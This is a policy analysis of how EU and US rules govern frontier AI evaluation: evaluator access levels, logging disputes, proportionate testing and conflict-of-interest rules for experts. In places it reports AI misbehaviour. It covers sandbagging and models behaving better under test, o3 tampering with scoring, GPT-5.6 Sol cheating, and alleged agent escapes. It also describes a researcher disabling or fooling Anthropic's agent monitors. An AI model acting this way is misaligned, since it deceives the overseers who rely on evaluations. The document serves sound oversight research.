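Even without a veto, the government could use 30 days of early access to a model to find flaws in hospitals' and banks' software and help fix them before attackers got the same tool. But *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported, citing three unnamed sources, that the US framework would not apply to open-weight models. It also noted that open models did not yet match the best US ones. The exemption is therefore less risky today, but once open models catch up, the government would be skipping the models for which early testing matters most.

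The EU's system offers little protection in this case. Fenwright would have to assess the risks before release, and the Code suggests holding back the parameters at first as one possible safeguard. But Fenwright would make the decision, and the AI Office might receive the full test results three weeks after people had started downloading the model, when a recall would no longer help.

A sensible change would be to require the model report a month before any open-weight release above the systemic-risk threshold, with no extensions. The EU could go further and borrow from its merger law, which makes companies wait while the Commission reviews a large merger. If the Commission misses its deadline, normally 25 working days for a first review, the merger can go ahead. A similar rule for open-weight models would need new legislation, but it would give the AI Office a veto without letting it delay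 a release by being slow.

### A model kept for internal use

Suppose Larkfield trains a powerful model and uses it only to write code and run its own AI research. The model could still cause harm outside the company, for example by escaping its test environment and attacking other firms' computers, as California alleges OpenAI's agents did.

An approval system based on release never applies to Larkfield, because it never asks to release anything. The US framework has the same problem because it counts its 30 days back from a planned release to partners, although Larkfield could choose to approach the government about a model still in development.

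The EU's rules go a little further because they can cover some in-house uses, but Larkfield could argue that research is not one of them. If Larkfield has signed the Code, it has also promised not to develop or use a model whose systemic risks it considers unacceptable. But its model report is due only when it places the model on the market, which it never does. The AI Office might learn something indirectly, because Larkfield's reports on its public models must outline how it plans to use other AI models to improve them over the next six months.

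To cover internal models, a law's obligations need to begin at some point other than release, such as the end of training or the first use outside the team that built the model. Requiring approval at that point would be difficult, because developers constantly produce new versions and have to run a model to find out whether it is safe. Requiring developers to give notice, combined with a right to inspect, seems more practical. LawAI, a legal research organisation, has called for something similar after recent failures to contain AI agents. Its managing director of US law and policy, Mackenzie Arnold, said that voluntary company reports were not enough and that governments needed to see more of how companies use models internally.

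## How much access evaluators get, and for how long

A right to inspect a model can mean anything from typing questions into a chat window to working on the provider's own computers. Deeper access lets evaluators find out more, but it also increases the damage that they, or anyone who steals their passwords, could do.

### What each form of access can reveal

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels. With "black-box" access, evaluators send queries to the model and read its answers. "Grey-box" access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings and the ability to train it further on the evaluators' own data. With "white-box" access, evaluators can read and change all of the model's internal states. An authority might also want access to the provider's code and computers,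 so the table extends slightly beyond these levels.

| Form of access | What evaluators can do | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | Send queries with the safeguards on | What a typical user could get from the model |
| Version without safeguards | Send queries to a model that doesn't refuse them | What the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards |
| Raw reasoning | Read the working that the model writes before its answer | Whether a poor answer came from inability, a refusal or deliberate underperformance |
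| Probabilities and fine-tuning | See how likely other answers were, and train the model on new examples | Rare answers, and abilities that ordinary queries miss |
| Activations | Read and alter the numbers the model computes as it works | Signs of deception or hidden ability that never appear in the text |
| Weights (the model's parameters) | Run and modify the model on other computers | Most of the above, without the provider watching |
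| Source code and hosting infrastructure | Inspect the software and machines around the model | Whether filters, monitoring and security work as the provider claims |

Probabilities are useful because sampling often misses rare answers. Suppose the model from Larkfield, the invented company in earlier sections, gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. Evaluators who ask 1,000 times have about a 90% chance of never seeing it. If the interface shows probabilities, they can submit the dangerous answer themselves and calculate how likely the model is to produce it.

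Deeper access also helps evaluators detect "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. METR (2026), a research nonprofit that tests advanced models, says AI systems are typically aware that they are being tested and behave better as a result. Evaluators can't easily tell from a model's answers alone whether it lacks an ability or is hiding it. The raw reasoning may show a plan to fail, at least while models still have to write out their thinking on hard tasks. Evaluators can also fine-tune the model on a few examples. If its score rises by far more than those examples could have taught it, the model probably had the ability already.

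The evidence for white-box methods is promising but indirect. Charnock and colleagues cite research that used these methods to find harmful behaviour that queries had missed. But that research used models with public weights, and as of January 2026 no outside evaluator had tried the methods on a closed model.

### Article 2 of the procedural regulation

Article 2 sets out what the European Commission can demand once it has grounds to evaluate a model. The list includes interfaces, internal access, source code, weights, hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while using the model. The Commission can ask for the same access as the provider's employees, and the list is open-ended, so it may be able to ask for more.

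The access must suit the aims of the evaluation. The Commission must specify in its decision the technical means, components, conditions and deadline for access. The provider must then ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation.

The Commission can also set minimum technical requirements, including for response times and throughput, the amount of work the system can handle in a given time. Slow access can ruin a test. Suppose the AI Office wants Larkfield's model to attempt 2,000 hacking tasks that take eight hours each. If Larkfield lets the office run 20 tasks at a time, the test takes about 33 days, compared with a little over three days at 200 at a time.

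The March 2026 draft already had most of the list, including employee-level access. BSA (2026), a software trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, complained that the draft did not tie the scope of access to the purpose of the evaluation, and the final text now does. PPC Land quoted the draft as letting the Commission order a provider to "disable and remove" logging that could track the Commission's activity, which the final text cuts to "disable". Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* described a duty in the draft to give access "in a timely and effective manner". The final text instead requires access without undue delay and by the deadline. The rules on throughput and on constraints that impede a test also appear to be new.

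Uuk had asked the Commission to confirm that its powers cover a model both with and without its safeguards. The final text doesn't mention this, but if Larkfield's staff can use a version without safeguards, the Commission can ask for it too. It is less clear whether Larkfield would have to build such a version if it didn't have one. The Commission might instead ask to fine-tune the model and remove the safeguards itself.

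### Whether the list goes too far

CCIA Europe argued that the list exceeds the AI Act, which it quoted as allowing access through APIs "or further appropriate technical means and tools". It left out the next words of Article 92(3), which are "including source code" in the text reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu. Legislators clearly expected the Commission to need more than an interface in some cases. Article 92(3) doesn't mention weights, but it would be odd if the Commission could read a model's code and not examine its weights, which determine most of what the model does.

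The industry's practical objections are stronger. BSA wanted the Commission to delete the references to source code, weights and employee-level access. It pointed out that hostile states and criminals want to steal weights, and that regulators otherwise tell developers to guard them closely. Each additional copy creates another opportunity for theft. BSA also worried that governments with weaker legal protections would demand the same access.

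BSA objected to infrastructure access because providers don't always control the computers that run their models. A provider may rent its servers from a cloud company, and an open-weight model may run on thousands of computers that the provider has never seen. BSA asked the Commission to limit the power to infrastructure that the provider owns or controls. The Commission didn't add that limit, although it could hardly fine a provider for failing to give access to a data centre that belongs to another company.

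Uuk's main reply is that tests through an interface can't identify some systemic risks. His example is METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3, in which METR described its set-up as "not robust to sandbagging by the model". This supports only part of his case, because by Uuk's own account METR lacked access to the model's internal reasoning, which a provider can supply through an interface. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators can also study activations remotely, without a copy of the weights, which stay on the developer's servers.

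CCIA Europe wanted interface access to come first, and this seems right for most cases. The AI Office needs only an interface to check whether Larkfield's model writes attack code for "classroom exercises". But making this order a fixed rule would be a mistake. If the model were excellent at ordinary programming but strangely bad at finding security flaws, the AI Office might never learn why by sending more queries through the interface. It would need the model's raw reasoning, and probably the ability to fine-tune the model.

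### The dispute over logs

Article 2 also lets the Commission require a provider to disable logs that could track or record the Commission's access, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Uuk supported this because a provider that can watch the tests could adapt the model to them. For example, if Larkfield saw the AI Office's queries, it could train the model to refuse those particular wordings before the next round. The AI Office might then conclude that Larkfield had solved the problem, even though the model still answered the same requests when they were worded differently. Uuk gave no example of a provider doing this, but providers have an obvious incentive to do it.

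CCIA Europe replied that disabling logs conflicts with Article 55(1)(d) of the Act, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to maintain adequate cybersecurity. It added that a provider might break rules enforced by data protection authorities or financial regulators. BSA was concerned that, without logs, a provider can't check whether evaluators used their access only for the stated purpose.

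The legal conflict with Article 55 is probably smaller than it looks, because the Commission would struggle to fine a provider for poor security after ordering it to switch off the logs in question. Other regulators' rules are a bigger problem, because a Commission order doesn't necessarily excuse a provider from them. Switching off the logs also weakens security. If a hacker stole an evaluator's login while the logs were off, Larkfield might not notice, which would be especially serious if the login gave access to the weights.

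As a reasonable compromise, the provider could record who connected, when, and how much data left its servers, but not what the evaluators asked or what the model answered. The words "to the extent necessary" leave room for this. BSA proposed a mutually agreed logging protocol, and CCIA Europe suggested controlled testing environments with logging left on. Either could work if the provider's staff can't read the content of the tests.

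The industry objects both to sharing weights and to disabling logs, but accepting one objection makes it harder to accept the other. The provider would have no tests to log if the Commission ran the model on its own secure computers. If the weights stay with the provider, the Commission needs some other assurance that nobody there is monitoring its tests.

### What outside evaluators have received

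Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators usually get black-box access, limited technical information, and days rather than weeks to work. The study relied on public documents, so some private arrangements may be better than this.

METR evaluated o3 and the smaller o4-mini over 15 days, and OpenAI shared some of its internal test results, according to OpenAI's April 2025 system card. METR caught o3 cheating in about 1% of its attempts. In one test, where the model had to speed up a program for a graphics chip, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. METR saw no sign of sandbagging in the model's outputs, but the card acknowledges that sandbagging would not necessarily show there.

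Access has improved since then. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it received the final model, a version without safeguards, and the raw reasoning. OpenAI also told it about incidents inside the company. However, OpenAI could have blocked METR from publishing conclusions that depended on non-public information.

Better access didn't produce a firm result. METR measures a model by the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if METR counted it as success. METR considered neither number robust. It also said that traditional pre-release testing can't show whether models are simply getting better at evading a company's monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to internal systems.

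A few evaluators have had that kind of access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI. Any of the four companies could have withdrawn without the public finding out.

The closest published precedent for employee-level access seems to be METR's work inside Anthropic. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), one of its researchers tested the software Anthropic uses to watch its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, although monitoring the researcher's notes would have exposed the attempts almost at once. This is better evidence for infrastructure access than the o3 case, because no one could have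 found these weaknesses by sending queries to a model.

| Evaluation | Published time | Access |
|---|---|---|
| METR, o3 and o4-mini (2025) | 15 days | Models before release, some internal test results |
| UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Less than a week | Model before release |
| METR, four companies (2026) | Assessment window of 16 February to 16 March | Internal models, raw reasoning, non-public information |
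| METR, monitoring at Anthropic (2026) | Three weeks, according to METR | Internal systems |
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | Not published | Final model, version without safeguards, raw reasoning |

### No minimum length for an evaluation

The Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found no leading company that had given outside evaluators more than that, and the evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a quarter of that time. The Code applies to testing that its signatories arrange. The procedural regulation covers the Commission's own evaluations and sets no minimum length of access. The deadline in its Article 2 is for access to begin.

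Short evaluations tend to miss dangers. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators given three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt existing ones or repeat those that failed. If they find nothing, the model may be safe, or they may have run out of time. A reassuring result from a Commission evaluation would carry official weight, and the provider would quote it.

The regulation doesn't specify how long access should last, but this matters less for the Commission than it would for an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill, because the Commission can set the length as a condition of access. It will also usually test models that are already on the market, so it has no launch date to meet. But an understaffed AI Office may be tempted to finish early, and a provider can call almost any period excessive because the regulation gives no figure for comparison. If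 the provider updates the model during testing, the Commission would need to require continued access to the original version so that all its results describe the same model.

Uuk asked for extendable evaluation periods that match the complexity and risk of the model. The Commission didn't adopt this. The proposal gave no number of days, so it would have left the Commission with nearly as much discretion as it has now. A better rule would make the Code's 20 business days the default and let the Commission depart from it if it gives reasons. For example, the Commission could end an evaluation early if a serious danger became obvious in the first week.

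Longer access also has drawbacks. The provider has to assign staff to support the evaluators, and testing before release may delay the launch. The provider may also keep changing the model during those four weeks, in which case the evaluators will have tested a version it never releases.

### Deciding how much testing is enough

EU law requires the Commission's measures to be proportionate. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, published in *Science*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) try to turn that principle into a method for choosing tests. Nine of them work at the AI Office, according to the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026), but wrote in a personal capacity. The paper concerns the tests that providers must carry out, though the same principle limits what the Commission can demand for its own tests.

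The method follows the three parts of the legal principle:

- A test is *suitable* if it gives enough information about the risk. It should reflect real conditions, detect meaningful differences in performance, relate to the particular risk and follow sound measurement practice.
- It is *necessary* if no other test is at least as informative and less burdensome. Burden includes money, computation and staff time, as well as intrusion into the provider's business.
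- It is *balanced* if its burden doesn't clearly outweigh the value of the information. This depends on how dangerous the model seems and how much the provider can afford.

The authors suggest that evaluators start with cheap tests and move to more demanding ones if the results are unclear or worrying. They illustrate this with three existing tests of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval points the model to the code that contains the flaw, so a model that still fails is unlikely to manage a real attack. BountyBench is closer to the work of security professionals but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the largest and most varied set of flaws and appears to cost the most.

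The AI Office could use this sequence on Larkfield's model. It would start with HonestCyberEval and might stop there if the model failed convincingly. Otherwise it would move to BountyBench, and then perhaps to CyberGym. The same reasoning partly supports CCIA Europe's preference for interfaces, because a demand for weights is hard to call necessary if evaluators could answer the question equally well through an interface.

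The method is weakest at the first step. A model's failure on an easy test is reassuring only if the model was trying to pass. A model that sandbagged on HonestCyberEval would avoid the harder tests, which are the most likely to expose it. The AI Office could reduce this risk by reading the model's raw reasoning or fine-tuning the model at the first step, but that would make the step more intrusive than intended.

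The authors also have no way yet to measure the quantities their method compares. They acknowledge that researchers still need to determine how much information makes a test suitable and when two tests are equally effective. Even their example ranks the three tests in words, without figures for cost or for how well each predicts real attacks. It is also hard to take the provider's capacity into account, since a small company may have a very dangerous model and little money to test it. The paper doesn't say how much weight each factor should get.

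For now, the method gives the AI Office a good list of questions but leaves most of the answers to its judgement. It may still help the office in court, where EU judges generally give the Commission some discretion over complex technical assessments. The office could defend a demanding test more easily if it had recorded which less demanding ones it considered and why they were not enough. The paper would let the office continue testing until it is adequately confident in its estimate of the risk, and gives that aim considerable weight against the burden on the provider.

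## Which ties disqualify an evaluator

Deep access to a model doesn't help much if the person testing it wants a particular result. An expert who hopes to work for the provider may stop testing too early, while one who owns shares in a competitor may describe a minor flaw as a serious danger.

An expert is independent if they have no ties that could bias their judgement. Independence differs from competence, which is the ability to run the tests and interpret the results, and from impartiality in a single case, which means judging that model fairly. An expert with no ties to industry may lack the skill to notice sandbagging, or may have decided years ago that every large model is dangerous. A former employee of the provider may be completely fair. Conflict rules mostly target ties because outsiders can check them, while nobody can observe whether a tie changed an expert's conclusion.

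Under *Article 92* of the AI Act, an expert who evaluates a model for the Commission must meet the criteria for members of the scientific panel: expertise, independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and the ability to work diligently, accurately and objectively. The procedural regulation elaborates only on independence. The Actuarial Association of Europe's *Response to the European Commission Consultation on the Draft Implementing Regulation* (2026) pointed out that the draft had no criteria for technical competence, and suggested looking for people who know statistics and model validation. Uuk wanted experts to have a record of independent technical assessments and be familiar with adversarial testing. The Commission added neither suggestion to Article 3, so it will have to set such criteria when it recruits experts.

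### What Article 3 requires the Commission to consider

When the European Commission assesses an expert's independence, it must take into account:

- shared ownership, governance, management, personnel or resources
- contracts with the provider under evaluation, or with any other provider, over at least the 12 months before the evaluation
- any earlier appointment to evaluate models for the Commission.

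None of these ties automatically excludes an expert. The Commission could appoint someone whose contract with the provider ended last month if it concluded that the person was independent. But it has to assess this properly, because the Act makes independence a condition of appointment. A provider could ask a court to annul a fine based on tests by an expert with a conflict of interest.

It is unclear why earlier work for the Commission is on the list, since it doesn't directly show whether an expert has ties to a provider. The regulation gives no guidance on how to weigh it. Such work might count against an expert who depends on the Commission for repeat work or has seen a competitor's secrets, or in favour of one whose work the Commission already trusts.

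The Commission strengthened Article 3 after the consultation, as a comparison with published accounts of the March 2026 draft shows.

| Part of Article 3 | Change since the draft |
|---|---|
| Shared ownership, governance, management, personnel or resources | None apparent |
| Contracts with providers | The draft covered "the 12 months" before the evaluation, according to PPC Land, and the final text covers "at least" 12 |
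| Earlier appointments by the Commission | Apparently new |
| Declaration of interests | New, since Uuk criticised its absence |
| Provider's right to submit observations on an expert | New, since CCIA Europe criticised its absence |
| Grounds for ending an appointment | Apparently new |

The right to submit observations is useful because a provider may know things the Commission doesn't, such as an expert's links to a competitor or involvement in past litigation against the company. However, the Commission may end an appointment on this ground only if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert fails the criteria. This high standard stops a provider from delaying an evaluation by objecting to every competent tester, but it also means that a well-founded doubt about an expert may not be enough to end the appointment.

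The Commission may also end an appointment if a material change in circumstances casts serious doubt on the expert's independence, or if the expert fails to protect confidential information. This leaves a gap if, for example, a journalist discovers that an expert concealed a consulting contract that predates the appointment. Circumstances have not changed since the appointment, and the evidence did not come from the provider, so none of the grounds clearly applies. The Commission could probably rely on Article 92 or on the expert's own contract, but the list could easily have included concealment.

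### Declarations of interest

Article 3 refers to the scientific panel rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) for the content of the declaration. Under these rules, experts must declare any interest that may compromise their independence or that others may reasonably perceive as compromising it, including relevant circumstances of close family members.

The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) has an annexed form on which candidates must list jobs, consultancy, unpaid posts and advisory roles from the past five years. They must also list research support, including "non-monetary support", that they or their institution received. If the Commission uses a similar form for evaluators, as seems likely, evaluators will have to declare free computing credit. The Commission will also learn about ties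 much older than 12 months, which the words "at least" let it consider.

The Commission must publish panel members' declarations. Article 3 requires evaluators to make a declaration but doesn't require the Commission to publish it, so an evaluator who isn't on the panel could tell the Commission about a tie without the public finding out.

### The medicines and food agencies

Uuk called the draft's criteria narrower and weaker than those of two EU agencies that have managed experts' conflicts of interest for decades. Both agencies exclude people automatically, but their look-back periods are less strict than they first appear.

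The European Medicines Agency (2024) bars people who currently work for a pharmaceutical company or hold shares in one, except through independently managed, diversified funds. For three years after leaving such a job, most experts face restrictions only on their former employer's medicines. Committee chairs can't have worked for any pharmaceutical company in the past three years. If the agency needs a specialist with a disqualifying tie, it can invite that person as an "expert witness", who gives evidence but takes no part in the deliberations or conclusions.

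At the European Food Safety Authority, experts declare interests from the past five years, but most past ties exclude them for only two years. EFSA (2025) lets a person who worked in the food industry join a scientific group two years after leaving and chair one after five. Private research funding disqualifies an expert if it exceeds 25% of their research budget in the group's field. Experts also can't review their own work, however old, unless one of the authority's scientific groups adopted it. Article 3 has no rule against reviewing one's own work, although an engineer who left a lab 13 months ago may have helped build the model under evaluation.

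EFSA enforces its rules more actively than Article 3 requires. It checks a random sample of declarations of interest twice a year and can ask for an expert's tax declaration. If an expert hid a conflict, EFSA can exclude them from its work for up to ten years. After suspending or dismissing an expert, it must review the scientific opinions they contributed to.

Strict rules haven't ended the criticism. Testbiotech's *Conflicts of interest taint the independence of EFSA* reported that almost half of the 16 members of EFSA's panel on genetically modified organisms were involved in developing genetically engineered plants, and that five had applied for patents on them. Testbiotech campaigns against many uses of this technology, and having worked on such plants doesn't prove bias. Testbiotech found these ties by reading the experts' public declarations, which is a good argument for publishing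 such declarations.

By contrast, the European pharmaceutical industry federation, EFPIA, warned that strict readings of the European Medicines Agency's conflict-of-interest policy could worsen "significant workforce challenges" as research becomes more specialised, according to Citeline's *EMA’s Conflict Of Interest Rules Must Not Limit Access To Experts*. EFPIA's members would benefit from looser rules, but the problem is real and probably worse in AI.

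### Few people can test these models

A few companies make the leading AI models, and many of the people who understand these models best have worked for those companies, taken research money from them or tested their models under contract. The METR researcher who tested Anthropic's monitoring from the inside would know where to look if the Commission evaluated that company, but the arrangement that gave the researcher this knowledge is also the kind of tie that conflict rules are meant to cover. EFSA recognises the same tension in its independence policy, which notes that interests and experience are what make someone an expert.

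AI developers often pay staff partly in shares. A former employee of a private company may be unable to sell their shares, and would then still have a direct financial interest in the company's success years after leaving.

The number of eligible evaluators depends heavily on which companies a disqualification rule covers. Suppose 200 people could do this work, and 120 of them have recent ties to one of six leading developers, 20 per developer. Excluding everyone with a tie to any of the six leaves 80 people, while excluding only those tied to the company under evaluation leaves 180.

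The argument for the broader rule is that apparent bias can discredit an evaluation even if the expert was fair. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) argued that the panel should avoid any appearance of a conflict. But the Commission replaced a condition about the absence of conflicts of interest with a narrower one about independence from providers, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025).

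The appearance of conflicts of interest has already caused trouble for the AI Office. Euronews (2025) reported that two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, were complaining to the European Ombudsman about alleged conflicts of interest at consultancies that the Commission had hired to help with the Code of Practice. A similar complaint about an evaluator would do more damage, because an evaluation that could lead to a fine is more sensitive than drafting support.

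AI evaluations may also need stricter rules on ties than medicines committees do, because a biased committee member has to persuade the others. An evaluator who works alone, or in a team of two or three, decides which tests to run and when to stop, and people outside the team may never learn what was left out.

### The Future of Life Institute's proposal

Uuk's proposal for the institute tries to deal with the small pool by phasing in the rules on past ties:

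- **Current ties:** An evaluator could have no ties to any model provider during the appointment. This would cover research funding, computing access, advisory roles and institutional dependencies as well as contracts, and would extend to the current interests of close family members.
- **Past ties until 2 August 2028:** These would not restrict anyone, so people could move directly from a provider into evaluation.
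- **Past ties after that date:** A conflict involving any provider in the previous 12 months would exclude the expert automatically. For the period from 12 to 36 months before appointment, the Commission would consider only ties to the provider under evaluation, and these would not necessarily disqualify the expert. Family members' past ties would not count.
- **Declarations:** Experts would publicly declare their own interests over the past three years and those of close family members.
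- **Later jobs:** For 12 months after the appointment, experts could not work for a model provider or form other ties with one.
- **Loss of independence:** The Commission would have to end the appointment of an expert who was compromised or had hidden a material conflict. Experts who became aware of a problem would have to report it and withdraw while the Commission decided.

The ban on current ties is the strongest part of the rules. An expert can usually end a research grant or an advisory role, but can't change where they worked last year. Banning current ties therefore leaves the Commission with more good candidates than banning past ones would, and current ties probably influence evaluators more.

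The transition period is too lenient towards people who have just left a developer. Until August 2028, an engineer could leave Larkfield on a Friday and start evaluating its model for the Commission the following Monday. The medicines agency's approach would work better. The engineer could test other companies' models immediately but would have to wait before testing Larkfield's. This would keep almost everyone in the pool of evaluators and remove the worst conflicts of interest.

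The 12-month bar on later jobs addresses the risk that an expert might write a mild report in the hope of a job offer. But it goes further than either agency's policy on outside experts. The medicines agency requires members of its scientific groups to report an intention to join a company and stops them from taking further part in its work, but it doesn't ban the move. A year away from the main employers in the field is a long restriction for someone who does one four-week evaluation, and it may deter good candidates. A bar limited to the evaluated company would restrict them much less.

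A provider's outside lawyers and technical experts who see the unredacted case file must tell the Commission if they join that provider or one of its competitors within three years of the investigation. The Commission's own evaluators have a continuing duty of confidentiality but no similar duty to report a new job, even if they have seen a model's weights. At a minimum, the Commission could write the same reporting duty into evaluators' contracts.

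### Ties to competitors

CCIA Europe is right that a tie to a competitor can bias an evaluator against the provider, though most discussion of conflicts concerns evaluators who are too friendly to the provider. If the Commission restricts Larkfield's model, Larkfield's competitors gain customers.

EU courts have taken this kind of tie seriously. In March 2024 the Court of Justice annulled a refusal to authorise a medicine for alcohol dependence, partly because the European Medicines Agency had consulted an expert with ties to rival products. The agency then tightened its policy, citing recent judgments. Experts with certain current ties to one medicine now can't assess others for the same condition. General-purpose models all compete to some extent, so an equivalent rule for AI would stop anyone with a current tie to one developer from testing any developer's model.

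The final Article 3 partly addresses this concern, because the Commission must consider contracts with "any other provider". It doesn't address CCIA Europe's other objection, that one expert may evaluate several competing companies. CCIA Europe warned that the expert could accidentally leak trade secrets, or give every company the same advice and so leave them all with the same security weaknesses.

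Controlling what experts can take away from each evaluation is a better way to address the risk of leaks than banning them from testing competing companies' models. The risk is real, particularly if an expert sees source code. But a ban would further limit the small pool of testers and make their results less useful, because an evaluator who has tested four models can tell whether the fifth is unusually dangerous. Experts at the medicines agency routinely assess products from competing companies.

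CCIA Europe also objected to using members of the scientific panel as evaluators, because the panel's job includes warning the AI Office about dangerous models. If the European Commission appointed one of the members whose tests led to the alert about Larkfield's model, that person would partly be checking their own finding. The panel's rules require the Commission to assess whether the evaluation could affect the member's panel work, but not the reverse. The simplest solution is to appoint a member who had no part in the alert.

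### A hard case

Suppose an expert, Vera Lindqvist, left a job at Larkfield 14 months ago and sold all her shares. She now works at a public university, where Fenwright, the invented developer from an earlier section, gives her research group free computing credit. She has evaluated one model for the Commission, and the AI Office wants to appoint her again.

Under Article 3, her job at Larkfield falls just outside the 12 months that the Commission must consider, but the Commission can look further back. The credit is a current tie. It probably involves a contract, because she or the university will have accepted Fenwright's terms, and it may also count as a shared resource. The Commission has to consider the credit even if she is testing Larkfield's model. Nothing excludes her automatically. The Commission could appoint her to test any company's model if it had convincing reasons, though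 it would struggle to justify choosing her for Fenwright's.

The agencies' rules don't apply to AI, but they show how a stricter system would work if it regulated models like medicines or food products. The medicines agency would keep her away from Larkfield's products for another 22 months. It would be surprisingly lenient about the credit, because company funding to an expert's institution stops her from leading an assessment of that company's product but not from contributing to one. If Fenwright gave the credit to her personally, it would probably count as a financial interest and exclude her from everything.

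The food authority (EFSA) would exclude her from the whole scientific group for another ten months because of her industry job, whichever company's product she wanted to assess. (As a public employee, she could still take part in its peer review meetings on pesticides, except on Larkfield's applications.) The credit would disqualify her only if it were a large share of her research budget. If her relevant budget over two years were €200,000, including the credit, and Fenwright were the only private funder, credit worth €40,000 (20%) would be acceptable, while €60,000 (30%) would disqualify her. Her earlier work would not count against her, because EFSA does not treat its own assignments as a conflict.

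Under Uuk's proposal, she could not take part in any evaluation until she gave up the credit. Before August 2028, she could then start immediately, even on her former employer's model. After that date, she would have to wait another 12 months.

| Rules | Larkfield's model | Fenwright's model | Another company's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 3 | Commission decides | Commission decides, but hard to justify | Commission decides |
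| European Medicines Agency, credit given to the university | No, for 22 more months | Yes, but not as lead assessor | Yes |
| EFSA, ordinary scientific group | No, for 10 more months | No, for 10 more months | No, for 10 more months |
| Uuk, before August 2028 | Yes, once she gives up the credit | Yes, once she gives up the credit | Yes, once she gives up the credit |
| Uuk, after August 2028 | Possible 12 months after the credit ends, but the Commission considers her old job | Possible 12 months after the credit ends, but the Commission considers the credit | Yes, 12 months after the credit ends |

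CCIA Europe did not propose a full set of rules, but it would have grounds to object to her evaluating almost any company. She has a tie to one of Larkfield's competitors and may have seen another company's secrets during her earlier evaluation. CCIA Europe also wants evaluators to be independent of the Commission, which has hired her once.

The best outcome is probably for Lindqvist to give up the credit and test another company's model. She should stay away from Fenwright's model for at least a year and from Larkfield's for longer, especially if she helped to build it. The Commission can reach this result under Article 3 as it stands, and it could make its decisions more predictable by publishing guidance on how it weighs each tie. Experts could then check whether a grant or free credit would disqualify them before they accepted it.

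## Who appoints and pays evaluators

Conflict rules deal with ties that exist before an evaluation starts, but the evaluation contract itself creates another. Suppose Vera Lindqvist, the expert from the previous section, gives up her computing credit and tests Fenwright's next model. If Fenwright hired her, she has a reason to write a report it will like, because it can choose someone else next time. Being hired by the Commission would instead give her a reason to find the problem the Commission suspects.

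| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who gets the result first | Who can end the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider hires an evaluator | Provider | Usually the provider | Usually the provider | Provider |
| The regulator hires an evaluator | Regulator | Regulator | Regulator | Regulator |
| The regulator's own staff test | Regulator's managers | Public budget | Regulator | Regulator's managers |
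| A licensed private body certifies | Usually the provider, from a list of licensed bodies | Usually the provider | Usually the provider | The provider can switch, and the regulator can withdraw the licence |

Who chooses the evaluator probably matters more than who pays. An evaluator who works for free still needs the provider's permission to see an unreleased model, and may be reluctant to lose that access.

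### Evaluators hired by the provider

A provider that signs the Code of Practice must have outsiders test a model with systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines an independent external evaluator as one with no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the provider. It doesn't specify how large a share of an evaluator's income the provider's fee can be before the evaluator is financially dependent, though 2% is presumably acceptable and 80% is presumably too much. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a July workshop on evaluators' independence and qualifications, which suggests that the AI Office thinks more detailed rules are needed.

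The provider must give these evaluators adequate access, information, time and computing resources. It can't store or analyse their inputs and outputs without their express permission, which gives them some of the privacy the Commission has when logs are switched off.

One of the Code's two exceptions lets a provider skip outside testing if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must raise no materially different risk scenarios, score at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and have no known differences that would materially increase the risk. This is sensible for a minor variant of a model that outsiders have already tested. But a provider may use a model released before July 2025 as the reference if it knows the model well and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. So it's possible that no outsider has tested either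 model.

The other exception applies if the provider can't find a qualified evaluator. The provider must have started looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. If it still can't appoint anyone, it may release the model, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

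Suppose Larkfield plans to release its next model on 1 March 2027. If it allows 20 business days for the call and another 20 for the tests, it has to publish the call by about 4 January. It should start sooner, because it also needs time to choose an evaluator and agree a contract.

This exception is necessary because there may be nobody available to test a model for a rare kind of risk, but it is easy to abuse. Larkfield could offer a low fee or unattractive terms, receive no applications, and report that it had tried to find an evaluator. The Code sets no minimum fee and doesn't specify how much more cautious a provider should be without the tests.

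The AI Office does get some information that could expose a half-hearted search for evaluators. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the model report must justify having no outside evaluators or explain why the provider chose the ones it did. It must also include any available reports from those evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows. If four other companies had found biosecurity testers that spring, the office would have good reason to doubt Larkfield's explanation. However, the office would usually receive that explanation no earlier than release day.

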